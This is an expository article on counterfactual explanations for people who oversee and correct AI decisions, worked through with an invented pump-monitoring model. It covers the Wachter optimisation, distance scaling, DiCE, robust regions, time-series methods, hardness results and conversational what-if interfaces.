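# Counterfactual explanations for people who oversee and correct AI decisions

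## What a counterfactual explanation says, and to whom

A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for an AI system to decide otherwise. In the usual example, a bank's model turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the bank explains that the model would have approved the loan at an income of £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, where they proposed that organisations explain automated decisions in this way. The approach was attractive because it requires knowing only how the output changes with the input, so nobody has to understand or disclose how the model works inside. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call counterfactuals the standard approach in machine learning for helping people understand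 what an algorithm has decided about them.

Wachter and colleagues had in mind decision subjects, such as loan applicants, who usually hear of a decision after it is made. An operator runs or supervises the system and can overrule it. Operators can receive the same kind of statement, but they want it for different reasons.

### The parts of the statement

In an invented example, a model monitors a pump's vibration and the temperature of one of its bearings, and advises either shutting the pump down or keeping it running. When the vibration is 7 mm/s and the bearing is at 84 °C, the model advises a shutdown. The operator had expected the pump to last the shift and asks why. The answer is that the model would not have advised a shutdown if the vibration had been 5.2 mm/s or less, with the bearing still at 84 °C.

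The answer starts from the actual input (7 mm/s, 84 °C) and the actual outcome (shut down), which philosophers call the fact. Against the fact stands the foil, the outcome that the asker expected or wanted instead, here that the pump keeps running. What links the two is a change to the input, a drop in vibration from 7 to 5.2. In symbols, let f be the model, x the actual input and y′ the foil. A counterfactual explanation supplies a changed input x′ such that

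f(x) ≠ y′ and f(x′) = y′.

For the pump, x is (7, 84) and x′ is (5.2, 84). The second condition makes the counterfactual valid, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model on x′. Wachter and colleagues define counterfactuals similarly, but add that every variable the explanation leaves out keeps its actual value and that the change should be as small as possible. A vibration of 1 mm/s would also have produced the foil, but the operator would learn little from being told that. Finding the smallest change requires a measure of distance between inputs, and different measures can pick out different changes.

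The counterfactual x′ is a single point, and its validity does not show that nearby points are also valid. In the pump case, "or less" adds the claim that the advice stays the same at every value below 5.2. That is true of this model but need not be true of others.

The foil is easy to overlook because people often leave it unspoken. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviews what philosophy and the social sciences have found about explanation, and argues that someone who asks "why P?" means "why P rather than Q?". In one example, Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the questioner expected the door to stay shut. It is a bad answer if the questioner wondered why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would be an equally good reason to do that. The same problem can arise with the pump. High vibration explains why the model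 advised a shutdown rather than normal running. But if the model could also have advised running at half speed, and the operator had that option in mind, high vibration might explain nothing, because it could be a reason for either.

This ambiguity disappears when there are only two possible outcomes, because a model that had not advised a shutdown would have advised running. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) makes the same distinction. Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are hard to tell apart in two-way decisions but differ when there are more classes, and existing methods commonly use the nearest alternative outcome as the foil, whatever the person was thinking. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025), which deals with smart homes and offices, instead uses one specific outcome that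 the user expected, such as a lamp being off when someone walked into the living room. It also distinguishes three ways a device can surprise its user: it may change when it should have stayed as it was, stay as it was when it should have changed, or change to the wrong state. The second case matters for pumps, because an operator who hears a bearing grinding while the model still advises running has as much reason to ask why as one who gets an unwelcome shutdown.

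### Two other answers to the same question

The operator could instead have received the causal explanation that the model advised a shutdown because the vibration was 7 mm/s and the bearing was at 84 °C. This explanation is true and quick to read, but the operator cannot tell from it whether a slightly lower reading would have changed the advice.

When a human wrote the rules, the two forms are closely related. Wachter and colleagues borrow an example from older work on expert systems, in which a program recommends a tax cut because inflation is high and there is a trade deficit. The rule requires both conditions, so it can be rewritten as two counterfactuals. The program would not have recommended the cut if inflation had been lower, and it would not have recommended the cut if there had been no deficit. A learned model has no written list of conditions to convert, so somebody has to find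 the counterfactual by searching through changed inputs.

Miller gives a reason, taken from the philosopher Peter Lipton, to prefer contrastive explanations. A complete answer to "why P?" has to cite all the causes of P, while an answer to "why P rather than Q?" needs to cite only what differs between the two. To explain why a program labelled a picture as a beetle rather than a spider, it is enough to mention the six legs and leave out the eyes, the wings and the missing stinger. The shorter answer saves a busy reader time, but it omits other causes of the label.

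Feature importance, the other common alternative, scores each input by how much it contributed to the output. If vibration scores higher than temperature, the operator learns which reading weighed more, but not that the advice would have been the same at 6 mm/s. Wachter and colleagues also object that such explanations usually come from a simple model that approximates the complex one near the case at hand. The approximation may be accurate for the current input and arbitrarily bad for others, and they found that estimates of a variable's importance can vary widely even when there is only one variable.

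The counterfactual has roughly the opposite weakness, in that it describes one change exactly and leaves out the rest. If only vibration appears in the explanation, the operator cannot conclude that temperature played no part. Wachter and colleagues make this point about race. Under the distance measures they use, a counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the model's treatment of that person depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

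### A claim about the model and a claim about the pump

Philosophers used counterfactuals to study causes in the world long before anyone applied them to software. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, used them to define a cause. In the simplest version, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of Suzy, who breaks a window with a rock. Throwing the rock caused the window to break because the window would have stayed whole if she had not thrown it. The entry reports that philosophers generally agree the simple version needs repair, and that it remains the main starting point for much of the work on causation.

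People do seem to reason this way. Miller describes an experiment in which Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked the eyes of people watching two balls collide near a gate. The participants' eyes followed the path that a ball would have taken without the collision. The psychologist Ruth Byrne has studied the uses of such thinking. In experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, people who used certain counterfactual thoughts about an event to form plans did better in related situations later, while people who dwelt on how things could have been worse did not improve. These people produced their own counterfactuals, so the experiments don't settle whether an operator gains anything from reading one on a screen.

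Wachter and colleagues use counterfactuals to describe the automated system rather than the world. They take statements from the theory of knowledge of the form "If q were false, S would not believe p", and put the system in the place of S. They state that such statements describe only what S believes, which need not match reality. In their example, someone trusts a person for being a Capricorn. It may be true that this trust would vanish if the person's birthday were in June, but we learn nothing about Capricorns from that.

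The pump allows two sentences that are easy to mistake for each other:

- If the vibration had been 5.2 mm/s, the model would not have advised a shutdown.
- If the vibration had been 5.2 mm/s, the pump would have been safe to run.

A counterfactual explanation supports only the first sentence, which is about the model and can be checked by running it once. The second sentence predicts how a bearing and its lubricant will behave over the next few hours, and more runs of the model can't confirm that. The model's training data may have come from pumps with a different bearing, or from years in which nobody ran a pump this hot. An operator who takes the explanation to mean the second sentence is treating the model's threshold as a safety limit, though no engineer set it as one.

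The two claims differ greatly, because a problem that Nelson Goodman described in 1947 applies to the pump but not to the model. He pointed out that "if I had struck this match, it would have lit" takes for granted oxygen, a dry match, not much wind, and endless other conditions, and that it is hard to say which background facts one may hold fixed. A model's inputs form a finite list, and the explanation keeps all of them fixed except the ones it names. On the pump, whatever brings the vibration down to 5.2 mm/s, such as throttling the flow or replacing a coupling, will probably shift the bearing temperature too, so the combination of 5.2 mm/s and 84 °C may never occur. Extra conditions can also reverse a counterfactual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the example of an Olympic athlete who would have won the race, but would not have won it with a broken leg. Similarly, the model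 that lets a pump run at 5.2 mm/s and 84 °C might advise a shutdown at 5.2 mm/s and 110 °C.

### Recourse, contesting and the check before acting

How useful a counterfactual is depends on what the reader wants to do with it. Wachter and colleagues listed three aims for the people a decision is about: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change for a better result next time. Advice on what to change is now called recourse, and Huang and Grote argue that it differs from contesting a decision more than people tend to assume.

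An explanation given for recourse helps a person get a different decision in future. A rejected job applicant who hears that one more internship would have led to an interview can look for another internship. The applicant assumes that the decision was sound, and the relationship with the employer is cooperative. The explanation has to name a change the applicant can make, so it doesn't help to hear that someone three years younger would have got the interview.

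An applicant who contests a past decision argues that it was wrong and that somebody should review or reverse it, while the employer may well prefer that no error comes to light. The useful counterfactual for contesting a decision is often one that the applicant cannot act on. For example, the fact that a white applicant with the same record would have got the interview is strong evidence that the decision was wrong, even though it is useless as advice. One explanation will therefore rarely serve as both advice and evidence, and an institution that chooses which counterfactual to send can choose one that reveals no error. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) proves that even a well-chosen counterfactual can show an error somewhere among similar cases without showing that the error is in the case at issue.

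The operator at the pump must instead decide whether to follow the advice on the screen while the pump is still running. Huang and Grote deliberately exclude such cases by assuming that the decision is fully automatic. They do so because a human with the final say may misuse a good recommendation or make up for a bad one, and the decision subject would then have to understand the human as well as the model. Their doubts about basing a complaint on a counterfactual therefore do not necessarily apply when an operator uses one to check advice.

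For that check, the change should be something the operator can compare with what they already know. It need not be something they can bring about or something the model should have ignored. The gap between 7 and 5.2 is 1.8 mm/s. If a loose sensor mount or a compressor next door could add that much to the reading, the operator has a reason to doubt the advice. The counterfactual gives no reason to overrule the advice if nothing on site could have that effect, even when a shutdown would be very inconvenient.

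### What an operator has, and what runs short

Access to the raw data makes a large difference. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, who is refused a mortgage because the bank has her ratio of debt to income wrong. She can work out the true figure herself, but a counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it named the ratio, and she has no control over which counterfactual she gets. They conclude that the bank would do better to confirm its records with her. An operator can check the data without such a hint, by opening the vibration trace behind the figure of 7, comparing it with last week's, or walking over to the pump with a handheld meter.

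An operator can usually also query the model as often as they like, trying 6.5, then 6, then 5.5. Huang and Grote want decision subjects to be able to test their own counterfactuals, but only a limited number of times, because with enough answers an outsider might reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. This is much less of a concern with someone who already works for the organisation that runs the model.

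Knowing what to try is harder. Huang and Grote compare the decision subject to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows their own life but not which part of it is relevant to the headache. They propose a case worker who knows the field and can suggest the right questions. An experienced operator already has much of that knowledge. Unlike Aisha, who can only ask the bank to look again, the operator also has the authority to act on what they find. They can leave the pump running and take responsibility for that decision.

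Not every operator has all of this. A loan officer who can override a score may see only the score, and the person on the night shift may be new to the plant. Lack of time is a more common problem. Aisha can spend a week on the bank's letter, but when a bearing is at 84 °C and perhaps still warming, the operator may have only a few minutes to read the explanation, check the sensor and try other inputs.

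## How the smallest decisive change is computed

Anyone can find the pump's counterfactual with pencil and paper, because the invented model is a short formula. It combines the vibration v, in mm/s, and the bearing temperature T, in °C, into a score:

score = 0.5(v − 6) + 0.1(T − 80)

The model advises a shutdown when the score is above 0. The actual readings, 7 mm/s and 84 °C, give 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. With the bearing still at 84 °C, the score falls to 0 at 5.2 mm/s, which is the figure the operator saw. The score is also 0 at 7 mm/s and 75 °C, at 6 mm/s and 80 °C, and everywhere else on the straight line through these points. That line is the decision boundary, and a method for computing counterfactuals has to pick a point on it. This is harder with most learned models because nobody can write down the boundary.

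### A penalty, a distance and a search

Wachter and colleagues turn the choice into a minimisation problem. Let s(x) be the model's score for an input x, t the score that the foil requires (0 for the pump), and d(x, x′) the distance between the actual input and a changed one. The counterfactual is the x′ that minimises

λ(s(x′) − t)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalizes missing the foil. It is zero when the changed input x′ scores exactly t, and it grows with the square of the miss. The second term grows as x′ moves away from the actual input. λ sets the weight of a miss relative to distance. When λ is small, leaving the input unchanged gives the lowest total despite the penalty, so the search has to raise λ until the miss is negligible.

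This is nearly the same computation as training the model. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the model's internal weights, while the search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. Wachter and colleagues used a standard training algorithm for it, and report that any algorithm able to train the model seemed to work equally well. The search runs as follows:

1. Start from random values for x′.
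2. Work out how a small change in each input would alter the objective, move x′ a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeat until it stops falling.
3. If the score is still too far from t, increase λ and return to step 2.
4. Repeat the search from other random starting points, since it can get stuck in a local minimum (a point that beats its neighbours but is not the best overall), and keep the best result.

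For the pump, suppose 2 mm/s and 5 °C each count as one unit of distance. At λ = 0.5 the best x′ is the actual reading. At λ = 1 it is 6.2 mm/s, with a score of 0.5. At λ = 10 it is 5.3 mm/s, and at λ = 100 it is 5.21 mm/s, with a score of 0.005. The temperature stays at 84 °C in all four cases.

The last of these answers is very close to 5.2, but it isn't valid. A score of 0.005 is still above 0, so the model would still advise a shutdown at 5.21 mm/s. For any finite λ, the search stops just short of the boundary, on the shutdown side. Setting the target slightly beyond the boundary solves this, but the software should still run the model on the final answer before showing it to anyone.

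### How the choice of scale picks the explanation

Millimetres per second and degrees have no natural exchange rate, so the distance needs a scale for each input. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation. To get this figure, take the median of the input across the training data, measure how far each case lies from it, and take the median of those distances. It describes a typical spread, and a few freak readings barely affect it. The distance is then the sum of the scaled changes:

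d(x, x′) = |v − v′| / (spread of v) + |T − T′| / (spread of T)

There are two ways to stop the shutdown by changing a single reading: lowering the vibration by 1.8 mm/s or lowering the temperature by 9 °C. Which change is smaller depends on the spread of each reading.

| Typical spreads | Vibration falls to 5.2 mm/s | Temperature falls to 75 °C | The explanation names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm/s and 5 °C | 1.8 / 2 = 0.9 | 9 / 5 = 1.8 | vibration |
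| 2 mm/s and 20 °C | 1.8 / 2 = 0.9 | 9 / 20 = 0.45 | temperature |

The model, the pump and the readings are the same in both rows. The 5 °C spread might come from the records of one pump in steady running, and the 20 °C spread from a whole fleet that includes pumps standing idle in winter. The explanation changes when the temperature spread passes 10 °C. An operator who reads the first explanation will probably check the vibration sensor, while one who reads the second will probably check the cooling. Both explanations are true of the model, so whoever sets the scale influences where the operator looks, intentionally or not.

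Wachter and colleagues show the same effect with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average and their score on the law school entrance exam. They asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With unscaled squared distance, the answer was a grade-point average of 8.4, which no student can have, and an exam score of 20.6. Grade-point averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so a change that is large for a grade-point average counts as a small distance. After scaling, the answer was a grade-point average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. With the sum of scaled changes given above, the grade-point average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

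That last difference comes from how the distance combines the changes. If the pump's distance summed the squares of the scaled changes, with spreads of 2 and 5, the closest point on the boundary would be about 5.56 mm/s and 82.2 °C, so both readings would change. Squaring makes small changes add very little to the distance, which favors changing every input slightly. With a plain sum, each further unit of scaled change adds the same amount, so the search puts the whole change into the input that lowers the score most per unit of distance. Explanations that change few inputs, which researchers call sparse, are easier to read and quicker to check, since the operator here has only one sensor to look at.

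### Fixed inputs and plausible ones

The closest point is often still not useful, so most later methods add constraints. The simplest is to hold some inputs fixed by leaving them out of the search. Advice to a loan applicant, for example, would hold age fixed. An operator might instead fix a reading because they have already confirmed it. Once someone has checked the 7 mm/s reading with a handheld meter, the counterfactual at 75 °C is more useful, even if the distance measure ranks it second.

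Inputs that take only certain values need separate treatment. In the law school data, race was either 0 or 1, but the unconstrained search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer answer. In an example about diabetes risk, they limited every variable to the range seen in the training data.

A combination of readings can be implausible even when each reading is within its range. Suppose the pump's records show that temperature falls by 2.5 °C for every 1 mm/s fall in vibration. If the search may move only along that line, it reaches the boundary at 5.8 mm/s and 81 °C. This plausible counterfactual changes two readings instead of one, and its scaled distance is 1.2, compared with 0.9 for the minimal counterfactual. Real data rarely follow a neat line, so a common substitute is an autoencoder, a network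 that learns to compress normal cases and reconstruct them. It reconstructs unusual cases badly, so the search can treat a large reconstruction error as a sign that a changed input is implausible.

Whether this constraint helps an operator depends on what they suspect. Wachter and colleagues defend treating the variables as independent. They argue that counterfactuals can be used to look for errors in the data, and that errors in different variables can reasonably be considered independent. If a loose vibration sensor were adding 1.8 mm/s to its reading, the bearing temperature would be unaffected, and the true values would be exactly the implausible 5.2 mm/s and 84 °C. An operator who suspects that a reading is wrong is therefore better off with the implausible counterfactual, while one who wants to know how the model would assess a pump running more gently needs the plausible one.

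The same argument applies to the scale. A spread taken from the training data describes how much pumps differ, but for finding faults the natural unit would be each sensor's typical error. If those errors were 0.5 mm/s and 2 °C, the two changes would be 3.6 and 4.5 typical errors, and ordinary measurement error would be unlikely to explain the advice.

### Several answers instead of one

Since one counterfactual leaves out the other ways to reach the foil, a method can return a set. Wachter and colleagues get one as a by-product, by keeping the different local minima from their random restarts. DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, builds diversity into the objective. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced it in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019). For k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ, it minimises

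(average penalty for missing the foil) + λ₁ × (average distance from x) − λ₂ × (diversity of the set).

The diversity term is the determinant of a table of similarities between every pair of counterfactuals. With two counterfactuals it equals 1 − q², where q is their similarity, 1 / (1 + distance between them). For the pump, with spreads of 2 mm/s and 5 °C, the counterfactuals "5.2 mm/s" and "75 °C" are 2.7 apart, which gives a diversity of 0.93. The pair "5.2 mm/s" and "5.1 mm/s" has a diversity of only 0.09, so the method chooses the first pair even though 75 °C is further from the actual reading. An operator who sees that pair learns about both sensors, and how the scale ranks them matters less.

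DiCE also replaces the squared penalty with a hinge penalty, according to *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026), which uses DiCE as a baseline. The hinge penalty disappears once a changed input is safely past the boundary. A further step can then make the counterfactuals sparser, so that they change fewer features.

These methods need to know how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, but some models don't provide this information. A decision tree's output, for example, stays constant and then jumps. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) lists three other searches that the DiCE library offers for these models: random sampling, a fast lookup among the training cases, and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate answers and keeps the best. In the paper's preliminary tests,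 the genetic algorithm did substantially better than the other two.

None of this guarantees a valid counterfactual. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), at least 96% of the counterfactuals DiCE generated with its default settings were valid on three data sets about income and credit. On hospital triage data, the share ranged from 68% to 99%.

### Ranges instead of points

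A minimal counterfactual lies on the decision boundary or barely past it, so a slight deviation can undo it. At 5.2 mm/s and 84 °C the model lets the pump run, but at 85 °C and the same vibration it advises a shutdown again. *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for computing a box in which every point produces the foil. The user chooses the size of the box, and the method places it as close to the actual input as possible.

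The method alternates between two problems. The first is to find the closest point where the new decision holds under every deviation on a list, and the second is to find a deviation within the box that reverses the decision at that point. Suppose the box should allow deviations of 0.4 mm/s and 1 °C either way. The list starts with only the zero deviation, so the closest point is 5.2 mm/s and 84 °C, as before. The worst deviation leads to 5.6 mm/s and 85 °C, where the score is 0.3 and the model advises a shutdown. The method adds this deviation to the list and solves the first problem again, which moves the centre to 4.6 mm/s. The worst corner of the new box, at 5.0 mm/s and 85 °C, has a score of exactly 0, so no deviation in the box leads to a shutdown and the method stops. The explanation is that the model would have let the pump run at any vibration from 4.2 to 5.0 mm/s with the bearing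 anywhere from 83 to 85 °C.

This interval counterfactual gives the operator more information than a single point does, because it allows for noise in both readings. But the ends of the range are easy to misread. The advice does not change at 4.2 mm/s, which is only where the chosen box stops. In an example from Maragno and colleagues, a bank would approve a loan at a salary between $50,000 and $54,200, but this does not mean it would refuse one at $55,000. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, have since tested such ranges with 236 people.

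The guarantee takes computing time. On a laptop, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per case, Maragno and colleagues needed about a quarter of a second for a linear model and from one to about nine seconds for a single decision tree. Random forests, which here averaged the outputs of 100 trees, took between two and a half and seven and a half minutes on average in the cases that finished. With the larger of two box sizes, the search hit the limit in 13 of 20 cases on a diabetes data set. For another kind of 100-tree model, it hit the limit in all 20. Computing time rose mainly with the complexity of the model and less with the number of inputs. A search that runs out of time still gives a usable result, because each round produces a candidate and the size of the safe box around it.

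### When the input is a stream of readings

A real monitoring model would probably receive many vibration readings rather than one, perhaps the last ten minutes of the signal, with thousands of values that depend on one another. The original search can change each of these values separately. *ConceptCF* (Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared this search with five other methods on five sets of time series. The search stayed closer to the original signal than the paper's own method did on four of the sets, but it changed every time point on all five. An operator can do little with the statement that the model would have advised otherwise if 3,000 readings had each been slightly different.

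*What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) sorts the methods for time-series data into six families. Several of them use real signals rather than making changes point by point. Native Guide, an early example, finds the most similar recorded case that the model puts in a different class and copies a stretch of it into the signal being explained. The copied stretch is realistic in itself, but an operator may not be able to tell which of its properties changed the classification.

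ConceptCF breaks the signal into named components, such as its overall level, its trend, the size of its swings and its fast and slow fluctuations. A genetic algorithm then changes as few of these as it can and rebuilds the signal. In one test, the model had classified a motion recording as walking, and the explanation was that it would have classified it as sitting if the swings had been smaller and the overall level had shifted. The initial candidates include the nearest real case from another class, so the method always has a valid answer to fall back on. For a pump, the explanation could be that the model would have advised keeping it running if the fast component of the vibration had been weaker. A maintenance engineer could compare that with the symptoms of a worn bearing. Jutte and colleagues have yet to test whether people understand these explanations better.

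A signal can look realistic and still be incoherent over time. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025) give the example of a person with diabetes, for whom eating fewer carbohydrates at one moment changes blood sugar afterwards. They argue that a method should make the change at one point, model its effect on everything that follows, and then check whether the prediction changes. On the pump, throttling the flow at 14:00 would affect every later reading, so throttling could not produce a counterfactual in which the vibration drops for two minutes and then returns to the recorded signal. The objection is weaker when the operator suspects a sensor fault, because a loose cable can corrupt two minutes of data without affecting the rest.

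They tested four methods on 100 cases from each of four data sets. On one set of heart signals, 10 to 40 of the 100 counterfactuals failed to change the prediction, depending on the method, while on another set none failed. The counterfactuals that did change it were highly sensitive to random noise, which any vibration sensor produces.

### What no method can guarantee

Better software would remove some of these problems, but others follow from what people ask of an explanation. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) list nine properties that a method might have. They prove that, for seven combinations of these properties, no method can satisfy the whole combination for every classifier and every case. The proofs cover any classifier whose inputs take a finite number of values, so the pump's readings would first have to be grouped into bands.

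Their example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend. It picks the beach on hot days. It picks the mountain if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing, and otherwise it picks the cinema. On a freezing day, with a friend who likes reading, the answer is the cinema. Two counterfactuals are available:

- If the friend had liked skiing, the answer would not have been the cinema.
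- If the day had been hot, the answer would not have been the cinema.

Both explanations are valid for this case, but only the one about the heat holds regardless of what the friend likes. For example, a friend who likes skiing still goes to the cinema on a mild day.

One of the impossible combinations concerns this difference. No method can always give an answer, mention only values that differ from the actual ones, and guarantee that those values rule out the original decision whatever the other inputs are. Another combination concerns statements of the form "if it had not been mild", which mean that the decision would have been different at any other temperature. Such statements are short and cover several changes at once, but none is true for the friend who likes reading on a freezing day, so a method that gives only such statements must sometimes return nothing.

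Nearly all existing methods, including DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues, resolve the conflict by giving an answer whenever the search succeeds, but that answer holds only while every other input keeps its present value. The pump's explanation is of this type. If the bearing can reach 120 °C, no vibration reading rules out a shutdown on its own, because at that temperature even zero vibration would give a score of 1. Amgoud and Cooper show that a method could offer the stronger statements where they exist, and an operator would benefit from knowing which type is shown.

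### How long an exact answer can take

Finding the smallest change can also be too slow. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects proofs about this for different classes of model. For linear models, single decision trees and monotonic models (where raising an input can only push the output one way), an algorithm can find the closest counterfactual in a time that grows moderately with the size of the problem. For neural networks of the common ReLU type and for ensembles of trees, the task is NP-hard, which means that no such algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Additional requirements can make an easy case hard. Even for a linear model, the task becomes NP-hard if the counterfactual must also pass a plausibility test, at least when that test is a neural network.

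Even a nearly optimal answer can be hard to compute. Artelt and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a value of Wachter's objective within any fixed factor of the best one for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, sums of decision trees or classifiers that rely on the nearest known cases. The result holds even for factors that grow exponentially with the size of the model.

The proofs concern the worst case, so the closest counterfactual may still be easy to find for a particular model and input, as it often was for the small networks tested by Maragno and colleagues. The new theorems also assume inputs that are either 0 or 1, and much less is known about continuous readings such as a pump's vibration and temperature. Artelt and colleagues conclude that people should usually aim for a good enough counterfactual instead of the closest one, and that an application that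 needs the closest may have to do without some types of model.

Checking whether a proposed change produces the foil takes only one run of the model. Showing that no smaller change would produce it is hard in general, and Amgoud and Cooper prove this for classifiers written as logical formulas. When a control room has only a few seconds, the software can therefore stop the search at a deadline, run the model on the best candidate so far, and display it if it produces the foil. If the model is a large network or an ensemble, the display should describe this change as enough to alter the decision, not as the smallest such change, because the software has not had time to rule out smaller ones. An operator who believed it was the smallest might wrongly conclude that a sensor error of half that size could not have altered the advice.

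## How an operator asks a what-if or why-not question

A search for a counterfactual needs a foil, which the operator usually has to supply. In a why-not query, the operator supplies the foil y′, and the system has to find an input x′ that produces it or explain what prevents it. In a what-if query, the operator skips the search and supplies x′ directly, and the system returns f(x′) after a single run of the model. Operators ask planners and rule-based controllers the same two questions, though these systems need different methods from classifiers to answer them.

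### Editing a case and running the model again

Suppose the operator at the pump remembers that this vibration sensor read 2 mm/s too high last month. They change the reading from 7 to 5 mm/s, leave the bearing at 84 °C and run the model again. The score is now −0.1, so the model no longer advises a shutdown. A repeat of last month's fault would therefore be enough to explain the original advice. An operator with no particular error in mind could look for the reading at which the advice changes by repeatedly halving the gap between a reading that leads to a shutdown and one that doesn't. The model advises a shutdown at 5.5 and 5.25 mm/s but not at 5, so the advice changes somewhere between 5 and 5.25.

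An operator can ask a what-if question by changing a reading and seeing whether the decision changes. This works well with two readings. With forty, the operator has to guess which ones to change, and if the decision depends on two readings together, changing either one alone may not affect it.

Google's What-If Tool was an early dashboard for these queries. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* that such point-and-click tools still require a lot of expertise, because users must know which analysis to run and cannot ask arbitrary follow-up questions.

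A what-if query can also cover a whole group. In an example conversation with TalkToModel, a system built by Slack and colleagues, a user asks about diabetes predictions for patients older than 30, and then asks what would happen if their body mass index rose by 10. The model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of these patients before the change and 69.9% after it. An operator could use a group query to check whether a surprising answer is limited to one case. The figures describe only the model, because the software adds 10 to body mass index and leaves glucose and every other column unchanged.

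### Naming the foil and limiting the search

An operator who cannot guess the right change can name the outcome they expected, and the software will search for a change that would produce it. If the pump can also run at half speed, the software searches for a different decision boundary when the operator asks "why not half speed?" than when they ask "why not keep running?"

Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, built an interface at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology that lets users hold inputs fixed or restrict the search more loosely. It runs a modified version of DiCE and gives each input a slider from −5 to +5. A high setting makes the search less likely to change that input and a low setting makes it more likely, but exactly −5 takes the input out of the search. The interface shows an error message if the restrictions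 leave too few valid counterfactuals.

If the search finds no counterfactual while vibration stays fixed, perhaps no temperature error alone could explain the advice. But this search stops after a set number of rounds, so a counterfactual may still exist.

### Asking in ordinary language

People type their questions into TalkToModel. A language model translates each question into a short program built from a fixed list of operations, and ordinary software runs the program, so the language model doesn't need any information about the classifier. One operation raises, lowers or sets a value in the data, which covers what-if questions. Another returns a chosen number of counterfactuals for a given foil, or for the opposite class if the user names none. If the language model mistranslates a question, the operator gets a correct answer to a different question.

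This happened fairly often with the language models of 2022. The best translator that Slack and colleagues tested reproduced the intended program exactly for 64% to 77% of questions, depending on the data set, but for only 24% to 51% when a question combined operations in a way that the training examples had not. An interface could display the translated query beside the answer to help operators notice mistakes. Still, after trying both TalkToModel and a popular dashboard, 73% of health workers and 54% of graduate students in machine learning said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel.

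More recent systems use general-purpose language models to translate questions into function calls. *SimXAI* (2026), which adds a layer to existing explanation chatbots so that they keep track of the conversation, describes one such function. The function takes the case, an optional target label and the number of counterfactuals wanted, and returns changes such as an increase of 0.2 in some feature. *Explainability Assistant* (2026) applies the conversational approach to models of energy consumption. *Show Me How* (2025), which uses language-model agents to put counterfactuals in context for people without expertise, warns that these agents are prone to hallucination. A function call keeps the language model from inventing the counterfactual, but the model can still add a wrong reason when it puts the result into words. Questions about a language model's own answers raise further problems,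 because the same model produces both the answer and the explanation.

If an operator types only "why?", the function looks for any change that flips the current prediction, unless the language model fills in the optional label with a guess at the outcome the operator expected. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people make this guess. About 50 participants read 15 short scenes, each followed by a why-question, and chose from three options the alternative (the "foil") that the questioner had in mind. Three other groups judged what might happen next, what was most similar to the actual event, and what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead predicted the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for what might happen next. This is some evidence against the common practice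 of taking the nearest alternative class as the foil, although distance in a classifier is not the same as similarity judged by people.

Language models did the same task with mixed results. Llama-3.1-70B picked people's most common answer in 12 of the 15 scenes and GPT-5.2 in 10. Two small models did so in 6 and 5, about what random choice would give. Newer models may do better, but real questions don't come with three ready-made options. An interface that lists the possible foils and lets the operator choose would be safer.

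### Why-not questions to a planner

Planning software works out a sequence of actions, such as a delivery schedule or a robot's route, that reaches a goal. When an operator asks why the plan leaves something out, the software can require it, plan again and compare the two plans. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) developed this into a general method in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*. If Π is the planning problem and φ is the condition that the operator wants met, the software solves the restricted problem Π × φ, whose plans are exactly the plans for Π that satisfy φ.

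In an invented example, a hospital robot has to carry blood samples from a ward to the laboratory. The planner sends it along the main corridor, which takes 14 minutes. The operator expected it to use the service lift and asks why it doesn't. When the planner is made to include the lift, the trip takes 19 minutes, with 14 minutes of travel and 5 minutes of waiting for the lift. The operator can check these figures against what they know about the hospital. If they know that the lift is idle at night, the planner's estimate of the wait is wrong for a night trip, and the lift is as fast as the corridor. The operator then asks about a third route, through the basement, and the planner returns no plan.

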